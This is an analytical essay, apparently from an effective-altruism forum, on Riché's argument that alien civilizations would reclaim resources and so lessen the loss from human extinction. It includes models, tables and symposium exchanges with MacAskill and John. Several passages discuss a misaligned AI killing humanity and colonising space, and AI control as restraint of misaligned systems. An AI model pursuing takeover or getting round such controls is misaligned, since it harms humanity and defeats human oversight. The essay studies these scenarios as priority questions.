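Riché argues that greater uncertainty should make people *more* confident in Civ-Saturation. If someone widens their range of possible densities in both directions, the added empty worlds hardly affect the average because they contain few copies, while the added crowded worlds contain many. This works only if the range includes densities of around one, and the empty sky limits how much the most crowded worlds can add.

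It also works only if copies count. The wide uncertainty in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* gives an average of 27 million civilizations in the Milky Way but a median of about one, and a 30% chance that we are alone in the visible universe. Counting copies gives most of the weight to the possibilities with many civilizations, which are what make the average so high. If copies don't count, the 30% chance of being alone keeps its full weight, and a wider range of uncertainty can easily increase that chance.

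A self-identified astrobiologist commenting on *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* thought the subject too speculative to guide what could be millions of dollars in donations. They said that producing a number doesn't necessarily make anyone more certain. They preferred to consider only humanity and its descendants, perhaps only within the solar system, which by their figures could still hold 10²⁷ future lives.

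Another commenter agreed that any particular guess about aliens is arbitrary, but said this doesn't justify setting the aliens' contribution to zero. That seems right, because Bostrom's picture of an otherwise empty supercluster is also a guess about aliens.

The second commenter went further, arguing that if beliefs about aliens are indeterminate, nobody is justified in calling any intervention that affects existential risk good or bad overall. As DiGiovanni (2025) explains in *Should you go with your best guess?*, someone with indeterminate beliefs sometimes declines to say whether one outcome is more likely than another, less likely or equally likely. Philosophers often model this with a range of probabilities instead of a single one.

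A high share recovered makes this objection harder to dismiss. Assuming humanity's future would be good, other civilizations that claimed 84% of its share would produce as much value as humanity if they used those resources 19% better than humans would. If they did better than that, preventing extinction would be harmful on balance. If they claimed only 9%, they would have to use the resources about eleven times as well as humans to produce the same value. So in a more crowded universe, whether preventing extinction does good or harm depends more on how humans compare with civilizations nobody has observed.

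Betting on EDT because of its larger stakes doesn't avoid the problem. *ECL potential objections and FAQ*, an EA Forum post about cooperating with distant agents on evidential grounds, gives an example. Suppose there is a 90% chance that acausal influence is impossible, in which case an action is worth 10²⁰. If acausal influence is possible, the action is worth between −5 × 10⁵⁰ and 10⁵¹, and nobody can narrow that range. The action's expected value then lies between about −5 × 10⁴⁹ and 10⁵⁰, so we can't tell whether it is positive or negative, even though the action's value is clearly positive if acausal influence is impossible.

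*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* compares such worries to radical scepticism. If people had to give up every conclusion they couldn't prove to a sceptic, they would lose almost all their beliefs, including the belief that the external world exists. The dispute is still active. In mid-2026 the EA Forum ran a competition for critiques of cluelessness arguments, and Tremlett and DiGiovanni (2026) organized an *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session, to help entrants understand DiGiovanni's position. The analogy is weaker for aliens than for most things, though, because people have a lifetime of evidence about the external world but no examples of what another civilization does with a galaxy.

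## Does this make preventing extinction less valuable?

Riché needs both Civ-Saturation and Civ-Similarity to conclude that extinction would be a smaller loss than Bostrom thought, because other civilizations would have to use the galaxies well and not just claim them.

### How much depends on what others do

Let r be the value other SFCs produce per unit of resources, divided by the value humanity's would produce. If others recover 84% of humanity's share, extinction costs 1 − 0.84r of the value at stake. (This assumes that humanity's own future would be good on balance.)

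| r | Loss if others recover 84% | Loss if others recover 64% |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 142% | 132% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 68% |
| 0.9 | 24% | 42% |
| 1.19 | 0% | 24% |
| 2 | −68% (a gain) | −28% (a gain) |

Riché uses r = 0.9. Multiplying this by 0.84 gives 0.756, which he rounds to 0.75, so he calls Existence Neutrality "75% correct". Like the 84%, this is a share, not a probability. It means that other civilizations would produce 75% of the value humanity would have produced.

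Riché considers 0.9 slightly cautious, because his actual guess is between 0.95 and 0.99. But his 80% range runs from 0.25 to 2, and he had spent only about a hundred hours studying the question. At the bottom of that range, extinction would lose 79% of the value at stake. At the top, well past the break-even point of about 1.19, the universe would be much better off without humanity's SFC. Even a drop from 0.9 to 0.5 would more than double the loss from extinction.

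### The case that others would do about as well

Riché starts from the principle of mediocrity, under which someone who knows nothing that distinguishes humanity's SFC from the others should expect the same of all of them. People do know something about humanity, so the question is whether any of it is a good reason to expect humanity's SFC to be better or worse than average.

He thinks we understand very little about how ancestry shapes the far future. *The Convergent Path to the Stars*, part 6 of his series, lists some of the gaps, such as what consciousness is, what is worth valuing, and whether a civilization's values stay stable. To take invented numbers, suppose humans are unusually compassionate, and that this would raise the chance of a good future from 50% to 70% if early values last. If there is only a 10% chance that they last, the expected advantage is two percentage points, and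 r is still 0.96. But the same uncertainty equally shrinks the expected effect of anything people do today to improve humanity's future.

Riché also argues that the civilizations that matter most resemble each other because they have all won the same competitions. The first is between kinds of life. Estimates of how quickly a given kind produces SFCs span tens of orders of magnitude, so the fastest kind probably produces them much earlier and more often than the others. He thinks this is most likely life based on carbon and water. Similar competitions follow between planets, species, regions, states and companies, and finally between the individuals who influence the first superintelligent AIs. He expects the winning species to live on land, learn from each other and accumulate culture.

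Some values might converge too. Evolution can favour cooperation among relatives, partners who return favours, and individuals with reputations to protect. Any society that delegates work benefits from honesty, because it can't monitor everyone. Civilizations that cooperate badly may destroy themselves before they reach space, though Riché expects this filter to be much weaker than the races.

The early races are better evidence about bodies than about values, and claims about the later ones generalize from a single planet. Cooperation between partners who can reward and punish each other needn't extend to beings who can do neither. Humans keep promises to each other and still run factory farms. Much of the value of a settled galaxy could depend on how its owners treat the powerless. Riché claims only that aliens are more constrained than people tend to assume, not that they share human values,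 and he acknowledges that the post doesn't review the arguments against similarity.

### Reasons to favour humans

In a passage quoted in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, Finnveden argues that if there are no moral facts for every civilization to discover, your values depend partly on your species, and other humans are more likely than aliens to share them. He adds that goals might converge anyway. Riché answers that an impartial person should treat humans and aliens symmetrically. If you value some things only because humans value them, you should also value other things only because aliens value them.

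That goes beyond what most people mean by impartiality. Someone can count everyone's welfare equally and still hold a particular view of what welfare is. A hedonist, for example, can care equally about pleasure in humans and aliens but see no value in a galaxy full of monuments that nobody enjoys, however much its builders wanted them.

This matters more if a few uses of resources are vastly better than the rest. MacAskill and Assadi's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) considers a version of this idea in which the best use produces over a thousand times as much value as almost all other likely uses, without endorsing or rejecting it. If that version is true, r depends mainly on the share of its territory each civilization devotes to the best use. If humans would devote 2% on average and aliens 1%, r is about 0.5. If those shares were reversed, r would be about 2, past the break-even point.

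The evidence about humanity's character is mixed. Brian Tomasik, also quoted in Riché's introduction, thinks humans are plausibly more compassionate than a random alien civilization, but that human descendants might also create more of what humans would recognize as suffering. DiGiovanni notes that humans have widened their moral concern over time, but also that they farm animals in factories, have committed genocide and show an unusual degree of planned aggression for a primate. He thinks arguments on either side are unlikely to be robust, and suggests that this may be a reason to work on improving future lives instead of reducing the chance of extinction.

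Aliens might also lack consciousness. The astrobiologist who commented on Riché's introduction could imagine aliens that behave in complex ways but feel nothing, and wouldn't deprioritize humanity's expansion without first testing the aliens with a perfect theory of consciousness. Riché replied that consciousness might come in degrees, in which case humans should assume theirs is average. If consciousness strongly affects behaviour, evolution probably favours it elsewhere too. If it doesn't, conscious creators seem no more likely than others to build conscious successors.

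These replies reduce the worry but don't remove it. If humanity's SFC were certain to be conscious, a 10% chance that all the others feel nothing would lower r from 1 to 0.9. But human successors might be unconscious too, which would move r back toward 1. The astrobiologist's demand for near-certainty goes beyond an expected-value argument, since they were unwilling to risk a universe without any experience.

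Each civilization might also have something irreplaceable. A commenter on *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?* suggested that humanity's descendants could have unique kinds of experience, and that a variety of species might be more resilient and interesting than a single one filling the galaxy. If variety matters in itself, counting value per unit of resources understates what extinction would destroy.

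### A model of what to work on

To compare priorities, Riché uses a simple model:

U = S·A + (1 − S)·C

U is the expected value produced with humanity's share of resources. S is the chance that intelligent life from Earth creates an SFC, and A is the chance that this SFC, if created, is aligned. Riché calls an SFC aligned if it has good values and can act on them effectively. He assigns an aligned SFC a value of 1 and a misaligned one 0. C is the value other civilizations would produce with the same share if Earth created no SFC. Riché sets C at 0.75 × A, treating other civilizations as about as likely as humanity to end up with good values.

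S includes AI successors. At the symposium Tremlett hosted, MacAskill distinguished human extinction from total extinction, which leaves no intelligent life from Earth. An AI that killed everyone and then settled the galaxy would cause human extinction but not total extinction. Because S includes such an AI, most work to prevent AI takeover counts as improving the future, not as preventing extinction.

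In Riché's optimistic scenario, humanity has a 50% chance of aligning its AI and always creates an SFC if it succeeds. If it fails, the misaligned AI spreads half the time. S is therefore 0.75, A is 0.67 and C is 0.5. He also assumes that equal effort shifts the odds of any outcome by an equal factor, so probabilities near 0 or 1 are hard to change. This means multiplying each effect by p(1 − p), where p is the probability being changed.

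| Work | Value if others recover nothing | Value if Existence Neutrality is 75% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing nuclear and biological risk | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Improving alignment, given an SFC | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Splitting effort between the two | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| "Plan B" | 0 | 0.12 |

The fall from 0.12 to 0.03 follows from the 75%. Raising S replaces what others would have done, so it gains A − C instead of A. As the two-world example showed, the value falls relative to improving the future but may not fall in absolute terms. Improving alignment stays at 0.22 because it changes how humanity uses resources it would take anyway.

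"Plan B" means making a misaligned AI less likely to spread through space. In the model, this has no value if the universe is otherwise empty, because a galaxy run by a worthless civilization is worth no more than an empty one. If other civilizations would otherwise claim those resources, the misaligned AI takes what they might have used well. In the optimistic scenario, extinction yields 0.5 and the AI's spread yields 0, so its spread is worse than extinction. One possible intervention is to give early AI systems a preference against colonizing space, which people could remove later if the systems remained correctable.

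However, Riché's figures aren't all on the same scale. He first adjusts the effects of alignment and Plan B so that equal effort moves equal amounts of overall probability, then also applies the odds factor to the conditional probabilities. If equal effort instead shifts each set of odds equally, the formula gives about 0.17 for alignment and 0.06 for Plan B, with extinction work still at 0.03. The order is the same, but Plan B looks less competitive.

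The case for Plan B also depends on several assumptions:

- A misaligned SFC produces nothing of value. Riché notes that Ryan Greenblatt and Paul Christiano think it might produce something good, while Wei Dai and Daniel Kokotajlo have raised the possibility that it would be worse than nothing. If it were worth more than 0.5 in this scenario, stopping it from spreading would do harm.
- Other civilizations are about as likely to be aligned as humanity's. Someone who thinks humans are unusually bad at this should set C higher, which makes Plan B more valuable and could make preventing extinction harmful.
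- People can influence an AI whose values they have otherwise failed to set. An aversion to space might be easier to instil than a complete set of good values, but Plan B helps only if this part of the training works when the rest has failed.

The result also depends on the 25% chance of no SFC, which Riché defends by arguing that an AI could become able to destroy humanity before it could survive on its own. A symposium commenter, finm, put the chance of total extinction this century at much less than 1%, largely because an AI that caused a catastrophe would probably survive it. MacAskill's estimate of 1–5% for reaching a point of no return is also far below 25%. If the chance of no SFC were 3%, with alignment still at 50%, extinction work would score 0.015 and alignment 0.25 even if nobody else would ever use the resources, so most of the gap between them would not depend on aliens.

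Riché speculates that some AI safety work could become harmful. AI control, the effort to restrain misaligned systems, might stop a weak AI that would have killed everyone but failed to spread into space. If a stronger misaligned AI later did spread, other civilizations would lose the resources it took. Riché considers it unlikely that safety work would become harmful in this way, and control can also give researchers more time to work on alignment.

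### The exchange with John and MacAskill

At the symposium on 17 March 2025, Riché asked for the best arguments against his hypotheses. Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker with a doctorate in philosophy, found Civ-Saturation plausible if there are other agents in the region humanity can affect. John found Civ-Similarity implausible because he has some control over what humans do and none over what aliens do, and because the best futures are much better than middling ones.

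Riché replied with his distinction between control and expected value, which is sound. You can steer only your own car, but that doesn't make you more likely to arrive safely than the average driver, because the others are steering too. John answered that he hadn't misunderstood, and that what mattered was his ability to shape the human future. This gives him a reason to prefer that future if he would make it better than aliens would make theirs. So his objection depends largely on whether human aims, or his own, deserve special weight.

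John then asked whether letting a misaligned AI loose would be much like letting another civilization take over. Riché said it wouldn't, because an alien civilization might still succeed in aligning its AI, whereas in the case of a misaligned AI, alignment has already failed. The alien civilization's expected value is therefore the average across civilizations, including those that succeed. This is a good answer as long as the misaligned AI produces less value than that average.

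MacAskill hadn't read the series, but said that the possibility of other civilizations had for some time made him more inclined to prioritize improving the future over preventing total extinction. He thought it could reduce the value of preventing extinction at most tenfold, and Riché agreed. The reduction is about fourfold at r = 0.9, but it reaches tenfold at r = 1.07 and grows without limit as r approaches 1.19. His estimate therefore holds only if other civilizations do at most slightly better than humans.

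He also doubted that anyone could fully accept mediocrity while believing that present actions can change humanity's prospects. If humanity's future is worth V, and a concerted effort could raise or lower that value, it is unclear which of these values we should assign to the aliens. MacAskill suggested comparing humanity's prospects with those of a randomly chosen civilization, which allows us to conclude that humanity is doing considerably better or worse.

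Riché answered that the problem is probably small if the possible values differ by less than 1%. He added that the differences may become large only once people are much more certain of the effects of their actions, for example when choosing the values of the first superintelligent AI. This answer defends Civ-Similarity but weakens the conclusion he wants to draw from it. If everyone's efforts could change the value of humanity's future by less than 1%, removing a 4% risk of extinction would do at least as much good, even after a 75% discount.

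MacAskill's comparison avoids this difficulty. Suppose humanity raised A from 0.67 to 0.9 while C stayed at 0.5. Extinction would then destroy 44% of the value at stake instead of 25%. Improving humanity's prospects relative to those of other civilizations would therefore restore some of the value of preventing extinction.

### Reception since then

Riché's series has attracted little direct criticism. After about eight months, the series page on LessWrong listed seven posts with scores between 3 and 21 and two comments in total. Riché conceded that including his estimate in a later model, which valued extinction at roughly zero, would add "lots of complexity without changing much the conclusions". In March 2026 a commenter linked to his introduction in a LessWrong discussion about which alignment research would be good for all sentient beings.

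*Beyond Existential Risk* reaches a similar practical conclusion through a different argument. MacAskill and Assadi reject Maxipok, Bostrom's rule that people acting for the impartial good should maximize the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. The rule makes sense if almost every likely future is either nearly worthless or extremely good, but they argue that many futures lie in between, and that decisions this century about AI, government and the ownership of space could permanently affect which one we get.

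In the main text, MacAskill and Assadi discuss alien civilizations only in connection with the idea that value has an upper limit, and don't consider whether they would claim what humanity leaves. Their definitions allow for this, though, because they measure the *difference* that life originating with humans makes to the universe. In Riché's optimistic scenario, that difference is +0.5 for an aligned SFC, 0 for extinction and −0.5 for a misaligned SFC. Having three distinct outcomes instead of two would give MacAskill and Assadi another argument against Maxipok.

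It is unclear how much this would change what people do. When a participant in the symposium asked what people would do differently, the forum user OscarD found it surprisingly hard to think of important examples. A more careful transition to advanced AI both makes extinction less likely and improves the futures in which humanity survives. Work on asteroids and supervolcanoes would lose priority, and work on the rights of digital minds would gain some. A fourfold discount could affect substantial sums, since Riché estimates that Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in effective altruism, spent 4% of its 2024 grant budget on biosecurity and pandemics and 18% on risks from advanced AI.

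In *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?*, Tabarrok argued that if morally valuable aliens exist, longtermists should be more willing to gamble on very good futures. For example, in an otherwise empty universe, a coin toss between a future worth 1.8 and extinction is worth 0.9, so a certain future worth 1 is better. But if others would produce 75% of the value of that safe future after an extinction, the toss is worth about 1.28, which makes it the better option.

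That gamble, though, has a 50% chance of killing everyone alive. The reasons to prevent extinction for the sake of people alive today don't depend on who gets the galaxies, and Riché accepts that they remain. At the symposium, MacAskill used the US government's figure of about $10 million per life to estimate that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point risk of a catastrophe that killed everyone in the country. Tremlett doubted that a figure designed for much smaller trade-offs could be applied to one so large. Even a hundredth of MacAskill's estimate would be over $10 billion.
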